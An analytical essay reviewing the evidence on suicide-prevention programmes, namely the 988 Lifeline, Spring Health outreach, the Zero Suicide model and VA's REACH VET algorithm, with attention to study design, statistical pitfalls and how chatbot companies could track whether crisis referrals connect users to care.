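Death records include people who would not answer a researcher's call. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes an analysis of these records that Vishal Patel and two colleagues published in *JAMA* in April 2026. They used the trend before July 2022 to project how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide through December 2024. They projected 39,901 deaths (95% confidence interval 38,924 to 40,878), and the actual number was 35,529, or 11.0% lower. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) describes the difference of 4,372 as lives saved, which assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without 988 and that 988 caused the difference.

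Patel and colleagues made several checks. They found no similar fall in England, which hadn't changed its crisis line, and no significant change in American cancer deaths. Among people aged 65 and over, who use 988 less, suicide deaths were 4.5% below the projection. They also found a larger shortfall in the states where 988 use had grown most:

| States | Growth in answered calls | Suicide deaths at ages 15 to 34, against projection |
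|---|---|---|
| Ten with the largest growth | 146.2% | 18.2% lower |
| Ten with the smallest growth | 23.6% | 10.6% lower |

The comparison between states also gives reason for doubt. A straight line through the two groups would put deaths about 9% below projection in a state where calls hadn't grown. Two points are a crude basis for a line, but this suggests that something other than extra calls accounts for most of the 11%. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who researches mental health policy at Syracuse University, told Scientific American (*Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*) that states with higher uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally. The result also depends on the age group. Patel told the Harvard Gazette (*Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives*, 2026) that the effect looked slight when the team first examined all ages, and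 that the decline among the young appeared only when they broke the figures down.

Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, found less hopeful results when they compared states by how many calls had gone unanswered locally before 988. States with more unanswered calls had more to gain from the new funding, and their centres later answered more calls and a higher share of them. Suicide deaths in those states didn't detectably fall relative to the others, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions.

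Both findings could be true. A shorter number that helped people equally in every state would lower deaths below the national projection without producing a difference between states. Hansen and colleagues also tested the effect of answering calls locally, and some calls that local centres missed would have reached a backup counsellor anyway. However, their design depends less on guessing how the national trend would have continued, so their study is the better evidence on whether expanding crisis centres saves lives. The claim that 988 has reduced suicide deaths remains unproven.

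### Measuring what counsellors do

If calls vary in quality, an average across all of them could hide a real benefit from the good ones. Testing this requires measuring how closely counsellors follow standards during calls. Those standards require them to assess suicide risk in every crisis conversation, but checking this has meant paying people to review calls, which is slow.

Imel, Pace and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to do the checking. A team of human coders first labelled every statement in 476 calls, 193,257 in all or about 400 per call, for elements of a risk assessment. The researchers then trained the model on some of the data and tested it on a separate set. They scored it with F1, which combines positive predictive value (*P*) and sensitivity (*S*):

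F1 = 2*PS* / (*P* + *S*)

The model's average F1 score was 0.86 for whole calls and 0.66 for single statements. If its precision and sensitivity were equal, an F1 of 0.66 would mean about a third of its flags were wrong and it missed about a third of the real cases. Whole calls are easier because the model can miss one question about suicide and still catch the next. A centre could therefore use such a tool to find out what share of its calls included a risk assessment, but shouldn't use it to judge a counsellor on one sentence.

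For detecting any risk assessment, the model's agreement with human raters was 98% of the raters' agreement with one another. This doesn't mean that the model was right 98% of the time. Four of the eight authors own shares in a company that three of them co-founded.

The tool detects whether a counsellor asked about suicide, so a counsellor who asked coldly would pass. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) instead uses a language model to score how well crisis text conversations ended. One of its authors compared 50 pairs of conversations whose scores differed by at least two points, and agreed with the model about which ended better in 47 of them. This was a fairly easy test with a single rater. The model also scored 94% of the conversations in which the person seemed to have stopped replying at 3 or below, but a transcript can't show whether they had given up or fallen asleep.

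Machine scores would be more useful if researchers combined them with later interviews. Researchers could then test whether callers did better when the counsellor had assessed their risk, without relying on callers to remember what the counsellor did.

### Phoning people after a flag

Spring Health, the company behind the VERA-MH test, calls members who may be at risk of suicide, whereas a crisis line waits for people to call. Its members, most of whom have access through an employer, regularly fill in questionnaires. If an answer indicates suicidal ideation, the member immediately sees a crisis number, and the system alerts a team of clinicians who work around the clock. A clinician then calls the member to make a safety plan and help book treatment.

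*Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings* (Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2025) followed 6,131 people flagged for suicide risk over six months. None had been in treatment on the platform in the previous six months. Clinicians reached 49% of them within 24 hours, and 71% of those at immediate risk.

| Outcome, estimated by the study's models | Reached within 24 hours | Not reached |
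|---|---|---|
| At least three appointments within 90 days | 71.2% | 59.4% |
| Another flag for suicidal ideation within six months | 17.0% | 22.6% |

People the clinicians reached also started treatment about a week sooner. If the call caused the whole difference in later flags, reaching 18 people would prevent one from being flagged again.

In the study by Graupensperger and colleagues, clinicians tried to contact everyone, so the study compares people who answered the phone with people who didn't. Those who answered were more optimistic about treatment at the start. The researchers adjusted for that optimism and for severity of risk, but not for every other factor that affects whether someone answers, such as having a private place to talk. The study had no data on suicide attempts or deaths. All six authors were affiliated with Spring Health.

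The article also gives conflicting figures for the share of flagged people who attended any appointment, 93.3% in the text and 87.5% in a table note. It compares the 94% of reached members who attended one with an estimate that 42% of people follow through on a crisis line's referral. With either figure, the comparison makes the platform look better than it should, because its members had already signed up for a service that offers covered therapy within two days.

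A chatbot company couldn't easily copy this arrangement. Spring Health has its members' phone numbers and emergency contacts, employs clinicians, and can book the appointment itself. It may also send emergency services to people at immediate risk whom it can't reach, a step that some users of crisis services fear.

### Following a referral to a completed contact

Most chatbot companies hand the user to an outside service and learn nothing more. Partnership on AI lists effective handoffs to real-world care among the open challenges for the industry. To find out whether a referral connected, a company would need the crisis line's half of the record:

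| Stage | What the company can record | What the crisis line can record |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | When the user saw it, and which version | Nothing |
| Attempt | A tap on the number or link | A contact arriving through a labelled route |
| Answer | Nothing | Waiting time; whether a counsellor answered or the person gave up |
| Conversation | Nothing | Length; risk assessment; safety plan |
| Afterwards | A survey, if the user agrees | A follow-up call, if the person agrees |

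Someone who dials 988 reaches the same network whether they saw the number in a chatbot or on a poster, so the call alone doesn't show where they found it. A referral's effect won't be visible in total call volume either, because a banner that led to 3,000 extra contacts a month would add only about 0.4% to 988's total. The most important step is to give each version of a referral its own link, text keyword or forwarding number, which would solve most of this problem. This would still miss people who saw the number in the app and dialled it later from memory, unless counsellors asked at the end of the call where they had found it.

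Weekly totals for each route would be enough for the company, without names or transcripts, and users might avoid calling if they thought the crisis line reported back to the app. If researchers need individual records, an independent group could hold them. *Developing Recommendations to Improve Crisis Line Supports for Public Safety Personnel* describes a Canadian precedent. The national line Talk Suicide Canada routinely recorded the time, length and risk assessment of each contact, and its terms of service allowed it to share de-identified records with researchers who had ethics approval. In the United States, a company would probably need an agreement with Vibrant, whose restrictions prevented Gould and colleagues from sharing their Lifeline data.

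The company should also warn the 988 Lifeline before a large launch and watch answer rates afterwards, because a prompt that increased calls could lengthen waiting times and leave other callers worse off. If a quarter of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate were American, and a better prompt led one in ten of those Americans to contact 988, the Lifeline would receive 30,000 more contacts a week, nearly a fifth of its current volume. About three quarters of its centres already report staff shortages.

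The last row of the table is the hardest to fill because crisis centres seldom learn what happens to people after a call. Richard McKeon, a former SAMHSA adviser who helped establish 988, told Pew Charitable Trusts that centres will need this information to keep improving. Since 2008, SAMHSA has had an initiative for centres to offer follow-up calls to people who report recent suicidal thoughts. Adding a few standard questions to those calls, including where the person found the number, would be a fairly cheap way to start collecting it.

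## Zero Suicide in six health systems

Unlike a crisis line, a health system that also insures its patients can often find out what happens to them later. Its medical records and insurance claims show later treatment for suicide attempts, and it can match its patients to government death records. Six American systems with such data have adopted Zero Suicide, a model for preventing suicide among people already in health care. *Zero Suicide Model Implementation and Suicide Attempt Rates in Outpatient Mental Health* (Ahmedani, Penfold and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attempts and deaths fell afterwards. The study measured the outcomes that matter most, but had to compare results over time, as a company would if it released a crisis feature to all its users at once.

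### From screening to treatment

Zero Suicide began at Henry Ford Health in Michigan in 2001, under the name Perfect Depression Care. It is a flexible set of practices, and includes advice on leadership and staff training as well as clinical care. The clinical part is a sequence:

1. **Screening.** Patients fill in a depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, whose ninth question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm.
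2. **Risk assessment.** A patient whose answer suggests risk gets a more detailed set of questions. Five of the six systems chose the Columbia scale, which Nepal and colleagues also used to write their simulated users' opening messages.
3. **Safety planning.** The clinician and patient write a safety plan together.
4. **Means-safety counselling.** They discuss how to make the patient's surroundings safer during a crisis.
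5. **Treatment.** The patient gets psychotherapy or other care, ideally designed for people at risk of suicide, and follow-up after any stay in hospital.

A patient can drop out at any step, but the same organisation is responsible for all of them, so it can count the losses.

### How many patients got each step

Ahmedani and colleagues give these figures for mental health care in the six systems in 2019:

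| Step | Eligible | Received it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 4,674,515 visits | 3,416,904 | 73% |
| Risk assessment after a positive screen | 128,996 people | 99,098 | 77% |
| Safety plan or means-safety counselling after a positive assessment | 19,528 people | 16,094 | 82% |

Each share looks respectable, and Ahmedani and colleagues describe the fidelity as moderate to high. But if these rates applied alike to everyone at risk, fewer than half would pass all three steps:

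0.73 × 0.77 × 0.82 ≈ 0.46

The true figure is probably much lower, because the 73% seems to be a mistake. Its source, *Suicide Screening, Risk Assessment, and Lethal Means Counseling During Zero Suicide Implementation* (Boggs, Richards and colleagues, 2024), reports that clinicians screened patients at 27.1% of mental health visits. Ahmedani and colleagues appear to have printed the number of visits without a screening, 3,416,904, as the number with one. Subtracting it from the total leaves 1,257,611 visits, or 27%. The 128,996 positive screens are 10.3% of those visits, almost exactly the 10.2% that Boggs and colleagues found, but only 3.8% of 3,416,904. With a screening rate of 27% instead of 73%, about 17% of people at risk would pass all three steps.

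Even the corrected product is only a rough guide, because the screening rate counts visits while the later rates count people. Someone who comes every month has twelve chances a year to be screened, but a patient who conceals suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire won't reach the second step however often they come.

The systems also varied widely around the average, and evidently differed in what they meant by adopting Zero Suicide. Screening rates ranged from 5.0% of mental health visits in one system to 85.0% in another. If the other two steps went equally well everywhere, 54% of people at risk would get through all three steps in the system with the highest screening rate, and 3% in the system with the lowest.

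Reach also differed between groups of patients. *Suicide Prevention Among People of Different Races and Ethnicities* (2025), which covers the same six systems, found that Black patients were 12% to 20% less likely to be screened than patients of other races and ethnicities. After a positive screen, though, White patients were the least likely to get a risk assessment. A health system that checked only one step could misjudge which patients it was neglecting.

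### Checking the care behind the record

Richards, Simon and colleagues, in *An implementation evaluation of "Zero Suicide" using normalization process theory*, examined what the six systems had put in place. Researchers in each system collected details from an average of 14 clinicians, managers and programmers. They listed between 19 and 55 current or planned practices per system and recorded whether anyone measured them. Screening and assessment had the clearest procedures and the most consistent measurement. The systems seldom measured how they kept patients engaged in care. Some didn't know which treatments their therapists were using, and few treatments were specifically for people at risk of suicide.

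A fidelity score built from such records will mostly describe the start of the pathway, because the later steps are harder to count. Yarborough, Ahmedani and colleagues explain why in *Challenges of Population-based Measurement of Suicide Prevention Activities Across Multiple Health Systems* (2019). A questionnaire score has its own field in the record, so software can find it, but a safety plan may exist only on paper that the patient keeps. Follow-up could be a visit, a video call or a secure message, with the same clinician or a different one, and someone has to decide which of these count.

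The definition of safety planning can change the result a great deal. The 82% in the table counts patients who got either a safety plan or counselling. *Development and Validation of Electronic Health Record Measures of Safety Planning Practices* (2024) reports a structured safety plan in the record for 40% of high-risk visits within a year of launch, with a range of 2% to 73% across systems. Some of the other visits probably included safety planning that the clinician described in free text or didn't record.

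Even when a plan is in the record, it may not be a good one. Richards and colleagues warn that its presence doesn't show that the clinician and patient wrote it together in a way that meant something to the patient. One response is to score the plan's contents. *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings* covers 266 plans from 61 clinics in New York State. Human coders rated how specific, personal and relevant each answer was, and researchers tested whether language models could do the same. "Call a friend" and a particular friend's name and number would both count as a completed line, but only the second would be much help in a crisis.

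An Australian hospital checked fidelity by reading patients' files. Porter, Dabkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Compliance with the Zero Suicide Initiative by Mental Health Clinicians*, developed a 41-item audit tool covering screening, assessment, the clinician's judgement of risk, safety planning, means safety, and education for patients and carers. Five experts reviewed the items, and two trained auditors then applied them to 334 records from five separate months, one before the staff's two-day training in February 2019 and four after it.

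| Month | Assessments needed | Assessments completed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019, before training | 36 | 28 (77%) |
| April 2019 | 19 | 11 (58%) |
| August 2019 | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| November 2019 | 31 | 22 (71%) |
| June 2020 | 32 | 19 (59%) |

These are the results for the hospital's general mental health teams. A specialist team that supports people after a suicidal crisis completed all 35 assessments its patients needed and the correct safety plan for 33 of them. The general teams completed the correct plan for 11 of their 299 patients, about half of whom had needed an assessment. The training had no visible effect, although the monthly numbers are too small to rule out a modest one. The specialists saw suicidal patients constantly, and this regular practice may explain their results better than any course. The audit covers only care that clinicians recorded, so it may understate what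 the general teams did.

There is some evidence that fidelity to the model affects patient outcomes. Open Minds' *Outpatient Mental Health Clinics With Higher Fidelity To ‘Zero Suicide’ Practices* summarises a study of 110 clinics, which found that those with higher fidelity were 69% less likely to have a suicide incident. Clinics with more staff or less severely ill patients might find it easier to follow the model and also have fewer incidents, so the difference may not come from the model.

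### Comparing trends before and after

Ahmedani and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of an outcome before and after a change. A simple before-and-after average would mislead if attempts were already falling, because it would credit the programme with a decline that had begun without it. An interrupted time series instead fits a line to the earlier months and tests whether the later months depart from it:

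rate = *a* + *bt* + *cL* + *dL*(*t* − *T*)

Here *t* is the month, *T* is the month of launch, and *L* is 0 before launch and 1 afterwards. The starting level is *a*, and the trend before launch is *b*. The coefficient *c* measures any jump at launch, and *d* measures any change in the trend. If the programme had no effect and nothing else changed, *c* and *d* would both be close to zero.

The study ran from 2012 to 2019 and included patients aged 13 and over with an outpatient mental health visit, typically about 309,000 a month. For each month, the researchers counted how many of that month's patients had a recorded suicide attempt, fatal or not, within the following 90 days. Four systems launched the model during the study. The table gives their results in attempts per 100,000 patients, with the last column calculated from the others. A *p* value is the probability of seeing a change at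 least that large if there had been no real change.

| System and launch | Monthly trend before | Jump at launch | Change in monthly trend | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, December 2017 | +0.44 | −4.38 (*p* = 0.43) | −0.69 (*p* = 0.04) | −0.25 |
| B, April 2019 | −0.11 | +1.55 (*p* = 0.55) | −0.65 (*p* = 0.05) | −0.76 |
| C, April 2017 | +0.04 | +1.45 (*p* = 0.18) | −0.13 (*p* = 0.003) | −0.09 |
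| D, October 2016 | −0.24 | +6.51 (*p* = 0.29) | +0.23 (*p* = 0.35) | −0.01 |

Attempt rates fell after launch in A, B and C, which is the study's main result. No system had a significant immediate change at launch, so the evidence for an effect comes only from the changes in trend. That pattern is plausible for a programme that staff adopt gradually. But with four systems tested, a cautious significance threshold for each would be about 0.0125 instead of 0.05, and only C meets it. C also had the smallest change. By the end of 2019, its fitted rate was about 30 per 100,000, compared with about 33 if the old trend had continued.

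System A's result looks much larger, but it depends heavily on the projection. The fitted rate of attempts rose from about 9 per 100,000 in 2012 to 40 at launch, and would have reached 51 by the end of 2019 if the trend had continued. The fitted rate by then was about 30, so the apparent benefit is 21 attempts per 100,000. About half of that comes from the projected rise from 40 to 51, and it's hard to believe that a rate that had already more than quadrupled would have kept climbing at the same pace.

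Ahmedani and colleagues write that system D showed no reduction but sustained a lower rate after launch. This is generous, since D's median monthly rate was 35.0 before launch and 34.3 after, and its earlier decline, if real, stopped.

The other two systems had adopted the model by the time the study began, so it has no data from before adoption for them. Henry Ford had the lowest rate throughout. Kaiser Permanente Washington's rate fell from 71.8 to 42.7, which is encouraging, but it may have been falling before 2012 too. Steinfeld and colleagues reported in *Proceedings of the 3rd Biennial Conference* that this system, then called Group Health, had raised screening from 15% to 90% of adult mental health visits. But its attempt rate in 2019 was still higher than any of the other systems' fitted rates.

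### Whether the model caused the falls

In 2019, Yarborough and colleagues planned to use systems that hadn't yet introduced a practice as controls for those that had. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the controls from the change in the adopters, so that anything affecting both cancels out. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that the groups would have changed in step without the programme. But the table shows that before launch, attempts were rising in A, falling in B and D, and almost flat in C. Ahmedani and colleagues considered the method but had to abandon it, so they could only make the weaker comparison of each system with its own past.

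Anything else that changed around the time of launch could therefore account for the results. The Kaiser Permanente systems had been sharing suicide prevention practices through a joint workgroup since 2016, so some improvements may have come before the official start. Most of the systems had also used the PHQ-9 for more than five years. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, updated its suicide prevention goal in May 2019, a month after system B's launch.

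The different start dates make a single national event a little less plausible as the explanation, since one event is unlikely to change the trend at three different times. However, systems A, C and D launched within 14 months of one another, and a gradual national improvement could look like a turning point at any of those dates. System B provides the weakest evidence because it had only nine months of data after launch, and its fitted rate had already dropped from about 39 to 30 before the programme started.

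The claim about deaths needs the same caution. Ahmedani and colleagues report significant reductions in B and C but not in A or D, where they say the study had too little statistical power. Two rows in their results table appear to be swapped. As printed, they imply that deaths in system B were rising by 0.95 per 100,000 every quarter for seven years, from a starting rate of 2.29. If the rows are exchanged, deaths there jumped by 0.95 at launch and then declined by about 0.2 a quarter relative to the old trend. After three quarters, the fitted death rate would still have been above that trend. System C, with almost three years of follow-up, would have ended about 0.5 below its own old trend. The results are therefore better described as a downturn in the trends of two systems, of which only system C's had lasted long enough to leave fewer deaths than expected.

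Deaths are difficult to study even in organisations of this size. At two deaths per 100,000 patients a quarter, a system with 50,000 patients would average one death a quarter, and one more would double that quarter's rate. Official death records also arrive late and are often expensive, and most health systems don't link them to their own patients.

Attempts are more common, but the count depends on whether a clinician recognises and codes an injury as self-harm. In October 2015 American health care switched to new diagnostic codes; the old ones had tended to miss attempts. Ahmedani and colleagues argue that this makes their findings conservative, because the true rate before launch was higher than the recorded one. That would be right for a comparison of averages, but in a comparison of trends the switch could exaggerate the improvement. If the count becomes more complete partway through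 the pre-launch period, it creates an artificial rise, and projecting that rise forward makes whatever follows look like an improvement. This may partly explain system A's steep climb.

A programme can also change how many suicide attempts are recorded. Staff newly trained in suicide prevention may record attempts they would previously have missed, which would hide a real benefit. The same could happen if a chatbot company improved its detector and its referral in one release, then measured success by the number of risky conversations the detector found.

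### A trial with random start dates

Stronger evidence comes from primary care in Washington State. *Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care* reports on 19 practices that introduced screening, risk assessment and safety planning between January 2015 and July 2018. It was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every practice eventually gets the programme, but in random order. At any given time some practices have started and others haven't, and a national trend or a new set of codes affects both, so it is much less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the programme. A chatbot company could adapt this design to the release of a new feature.

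The trial covered more than 300,000 patients and 1.5 million visits. Kaiser Permanente Institute for Health Policy's *Integrating suicide prevention approaches into primary care* (2026) reports that suicide attempts within 90 days fell from 6.0 to 4.5 per 10,000 visits, a 25% reduction.

It is less clear how the programme achieved this. The use of safety plans rose only from 32.8 to 38.3 per 10,000 patients. If the plans alone were responsible, roughly every four extra plans would have prevented an attempt, which seems implausible. The screening conversation or later treatment may also have helped, and chance may have enlarged the effect. The result also comes from a secondary analysis, so it would be good to see another trial confirm it. The practices had facilitators, prompts in the medical record and regular performance monitoring, so a clinic that only handed out the questionnaire shouldn't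 expect the same benefit.

The trial makes Ahmedani and colleagues' interpretation more plausible, because several of the same practices reduced suicide attempts when the order of who got them was randomized. It doesn't show whether Zero Suicide worked in the mental health clinics they studied, where patients and treatments differ from those in the trial.

### Earlier claims and the critics

Zero Suicide's reputation comes largely from the results at its first site, Henry Ford. Yarborough and colleagues describe a fall of nearly 80% in the suicide death rate among Henry Ford's behavioural health patients, which lasted for more than a decade. Johnson (2025), in *Suicides and attempts fall in health systems implementing the 'Zero Suicide Model'*, adds that the system had no patient suicides in 2009. One such year could be due to chance, since a service that expects three deaths a year will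 have none about one year in 20 (*e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05). A decade of low rates is much harder to attribute to chance, but it came from a single organisation without a control group, and an organisation that invents a programme is likely to have unusually committed leaders. None of the four later adopters had a fall in attempts close to that size, though their follow-up was shorter.

Porter and colleagues cite an analysis from a large public mental health service in Australia, where repeat suicide attempts fell by 65% and the time between attempts grew longer. They give the same percentage for the fall in suicides at Centerstone, a provider in Tennessee. Both figures are second-hand and may not be exact, but Ahmedani and colleagues also describe the Australian research as finding fewer repeat attempts. People who have already attempted suicide are at much higher risk than the average patient, so a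 programme could plausibly help them more.

The six-system study was uncontrolled and had mixed results, so it doesn't prove that the model works beyond its place of origin, although Henry Ford Health's *Researchers Have a Proven Prescription for Reducing Suicide Rates* (2025) announced it as proof. In the same announcement, the psychiatrist Gregory Simon, a co-author of the study, made the more defensible point that health systems may previously have had no organised way of finding and helping people at risk.

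Some critics say the goal implied by the name creates unrealistic expectations. *Consumer and Carer Perspectives of a Zero Suicide Prevention Program*, a study from Australia's Gold Coast, describes the framework's underlying belief that every suicide is preventable within a "system", which a family or clinician might hear as blame after a death. The framework tries to prevent this by assigning responsibility to the system instead of individual clinicians, and by calling for a culture without blame. *One Size Does Not Fit All* acknowledges the controversy over the name but calls Zero Suicide the most influential policy initiative in the history of suicide prevention. That may be true, but influence doesn't show that the model works. Trials supporting individual parts of it, such as safety planning and certain psychotherapies, are better evidence. Richards and colleagues caution that those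 trials enrolled volunteers, and that nobody knows which combination of practices works best in ordinary care.

Others doubt the value of screening everyone. Craig Bryan, a psychologist at Ohio State University, told MDedge that suicidal thoughts can change within hours, so a questionnaire may catch someone at an unrepresentative moment. *The Zero Suicide Model* (Brodsky, Spruch-Feiner and Stanley, 2018) also describes risk as fluctuating, but gives this as a reason to keep assessing patients. Bryan also worries about what to do with everyone who screens positive, given the shortage of mental health care.

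Clinicians in the six systems assessed 99,098 people and found 19,528 at high risk, or about one in five. This second step therefore spared most people with a positive screen from more intensive care they may not have needed, but it took a great deal of clinicians' time. These were large organisations whose patients had insurance and could see a therapist within the same system. A clinic with a long waiting list could screen just as well but have much less care to offer afterwards.

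## REACH VET, outreach to veterans flagged by an algorithm

Zero Suicide starts with a questionnaire, which misses patients who don't report suicidal thoughts. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, McCarthy's slides on the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), reports that 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative on the PHQ-9's question about such thoughts. In 2017 VHA, the health system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), launched REACH VET, a programme that estimates risk from medical records instead and asks clinicians to contact the patients with the highest scores.

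### From a monthly score to a phone call

Every month, software scores the suicide risk of each patient who has had VHA care in the past two years, more than six million people. It uses 61 variables, including past suicide attempts, diagnoses, prescriptions and recent emergency visits. Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017) developed the model with penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors and discards those that contribute little. It identified about as many of the patients who died by suicide as an earlier 381-variable model did.

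The programme flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each facility, or 6,000 to 7,000 people a month nationally. According to GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), seven facilities each had between 16 and 46 flagged veterans in June 2021. A coordinator passes each name to a clinician, who reviews the patient's care, considers changes such as a safety plan or closer follow-up, and contacts the patient. The calls have no script. In Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), VA's suicide prevention director said that clinicians tell veterans they have been identified as at elevated risk, offer resources and ask what would help.

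VHA recorded how often staff completed each step. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Clinician tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Attempts at contact that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |
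| Flagged patients whom clinicians reached | 32% | 61% | 88% |

The main evaluation covers patients flagged between March 2017 and December 2018, so its results include many people whom nobody reached. Outreach delivered as fully as it was by 2021 might produce better results.

### Triple differences

The model flags people partly because they have recently attempted suicide or visited an emergency department. Many will do better over the next few months through regression to the mean, whether or not anyone calls them. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by running the algorithm on records from March 2014 to December 2015, before REACH VET existed, to identify the patients it would have flagged.

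They then made three subtractions:

1. For each flagged patient, subtract the outcome in the six months before the flag from the outcome in the six months after it. This gives the change over time.
2. Calculate the same change for patients just below the cut-off, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%, and subtract it. This gives a difference-in-differences.
3. Do all of this for the earlier period and subtract the result. This removes any difference between the tiers that existed without the programme, such as a stronger regression to the mean in the top tier.

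The table shows the calculation for the share of patients with a documented nonfatal suicide attempt, in percentage points.

| Period | Change in the top 0.1% | Change in the tier below | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH VET, 2017–2018 | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Before REACH VET, 2014–2015 | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Triple difference | | | −2 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a fall of 10 points under the programme, but similar patients had a fall of 7 points when there was no programme. A chatbot company that compared flagged users before and after a new feature would probably overestimate the feature's effect in the same way.

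The evaluation's total of 173,313 people combines all four groups. Only 40,816 of them were in the top tier while REACH VET was running, and the intention-to-treat analysis included all of these, whether or not they received outreach.

Triple differences still relies on the assumption that the gap between the two tiers' changes would have stayed the same without the programme. McCarthy and colleagues checked trends over the two years before each flag. Small but statistically significant differences in trend remained for every outcome except those about appointments, so the evidence on attempts is weaker than the evidence on appointments.

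### Appointments, safety plans and attempts

The table gives the estimated effects over six months, with and without adjustment for age and sex. The researchers used ordinary difference-in-differences for new safety plans and deaths, which could only be measured after the flag.

| Outcome | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments per person | +0.39 | +0.31 |
| Share of appointments missed | −1 point | −1 point |
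| New safety plan, among people without one in the past two years | +3.6 points | +7.7 points |
| Inpatient mental health admissions per person | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Days with an emergency visit per person | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Any documented nonfatal attempt | −2 points | −5 points |
| Death by suicide | +0.05 points (not significant) | +0.07 points (not significant) |

The estimated gain in appointments is small and depends on the change in the lower tier. Flagged patients' completed appointments rose by 3.94 per person during the programme, less than the rise of 4.38 in the earlier period. The estimate is positive only because the rise in the lower tier shrank by more, from 2.36 to 1.53. If something slowed the growth in appointments throughout VHA, the method corrects for it. But if clinicians made time for flagged patients by seeing patients just below the cut-off less often, the estimated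 benefit would include that loss.

The reported reduction in attempts is 5 percentage points, although it is usually quoted as 5%. Simple subtraction gives a reduction of 2 points, which statistical adjustment raised to 5. Adjusting for sex and age at the time of the flag should not change the result, because both are the same for each patient in the two halves of the before-and-after comparison. The increase probably comes from the form of the statistical model. The 2-point estimate is safer, and it would still mean one fewer person with a documented attempt for every 50 flagged.

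The way VHA records attempts could bias this estimate in either direction. As with Zero Suicide, closer attention to patients may have uncovered more attempts and hidden some of the benefit. But if staff recorded attempts more fully in 2017 than in 2014, the model would have flagged more people because of a recent attempt, and attempts in the top tier would have fallen more steeply afterwards even without outreach. The reduction in attempts is promising, but this study can't establish that the calls caused it.

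### No detectable change in deaths

During the programme, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients with cause-of-death data (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) in the earlier period. After adjustment and comparison with the lower tiers, the estimate was 7 more deaths per 10,000 people (95% confidence interval, 6 fewer to 19 more). Six fewer would be a reduction of about a quarter, so the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit. McCarthy and colleagues calculated that detecting a 10% reduction would take at least 430,598 observations, nearly three times as many as they had.

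*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) added patients flagged up to June 2021 and followed deaths for up to two years. It used hazard ratios to compare death rates between groups. During the programme, flagged patients died by suicide in the first six months at 1.65 times the rate of patients in the tier below, compared with 1.40 times before the programme. The ratio of the first figure to the second is 1.18, and a ratio below 1 would favour the programme. The ratio was 1.25 at 12 months and 0.92 at 24 months. None of the three ratios differed significantly from 1.

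The 24-month interval runs from 0.68 to 1.24, which is compatible with a reduction of about a third or an increase of about a quarter. The 12-month interval starts at 0.94, so a large benefit within the first year is unlikely if the two periods are comparable. Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients, but their study had at most 266,246 observations.

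The programme may also prevent attempts without preventing deaths. Dent and colleagues note that people who die by suicide tend to be older, more often male and in worse physical health than those who survive an attempt. Outreach might work less well for them, but neither evaluation tested this.

### Where the 0.05% and 98.1% come from

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) tested the model itself in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*. They reconstructed patients' scores for five months of 2018 and checked who died by suicide in the next 30 days. The positive predictive value was 0.05%. The model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths (the false negative rate), so its sensitivity was 1.9%.

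Both figures use the programme's own threshold, the top 0.1%. In an average month, that was 6,276 patients out of 6.28 million, and 3.4 of the 179 suicide deaths were among them:

- Positive predictive value: 3.4 / 6,276 = 0.054%
- False negative rate: 1 − 3.4 / 179 = 98.1%

Even a perfect model would have had a positive predictive value of only about 2.8%, because the programme flags 35 times as many people as die by suicide in a month. The value also depends on the 30-day window. Over six months, 0.28% of flagged patients in the 2021 evaluation died by suicide, five times the monthly figure.

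When attempts are counted along with deaths, about 325 of the same 6,276 patients (one in 19) had an event within 30 days, 170 times the rate among everyone else. The model still missed 85.5% of the suicide attempts and deaths across all patients.

### Why most deaths fall outside a small group

A flagged group's share of all deaths equals its share of patients multiplied by its death rate relative to the average. A group with 0.1% of patients and 19 times the average death rate therefore accounts for 1.9% of deaths. A group that small would need 1,000 times the average rate to account for every death.

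Flagging more people helps, but the additional people are at lower risk. *Predictive modeling and concentration of the risk of suicide* (McCarthy, Bossarte and colleagues, 2015) gives the relative rates for the original 381-variable model over a year. The other columns are calculated assuming 6.28 million patients.

| Group flagged | Patients | Suicide rate relative to average | Share of suicides |
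|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 6,300 | 30 | 3% |
| Top 1% | 63,000 | 12 | 12% |
| Top 5% | 314,000 | 5.7 | 28% |

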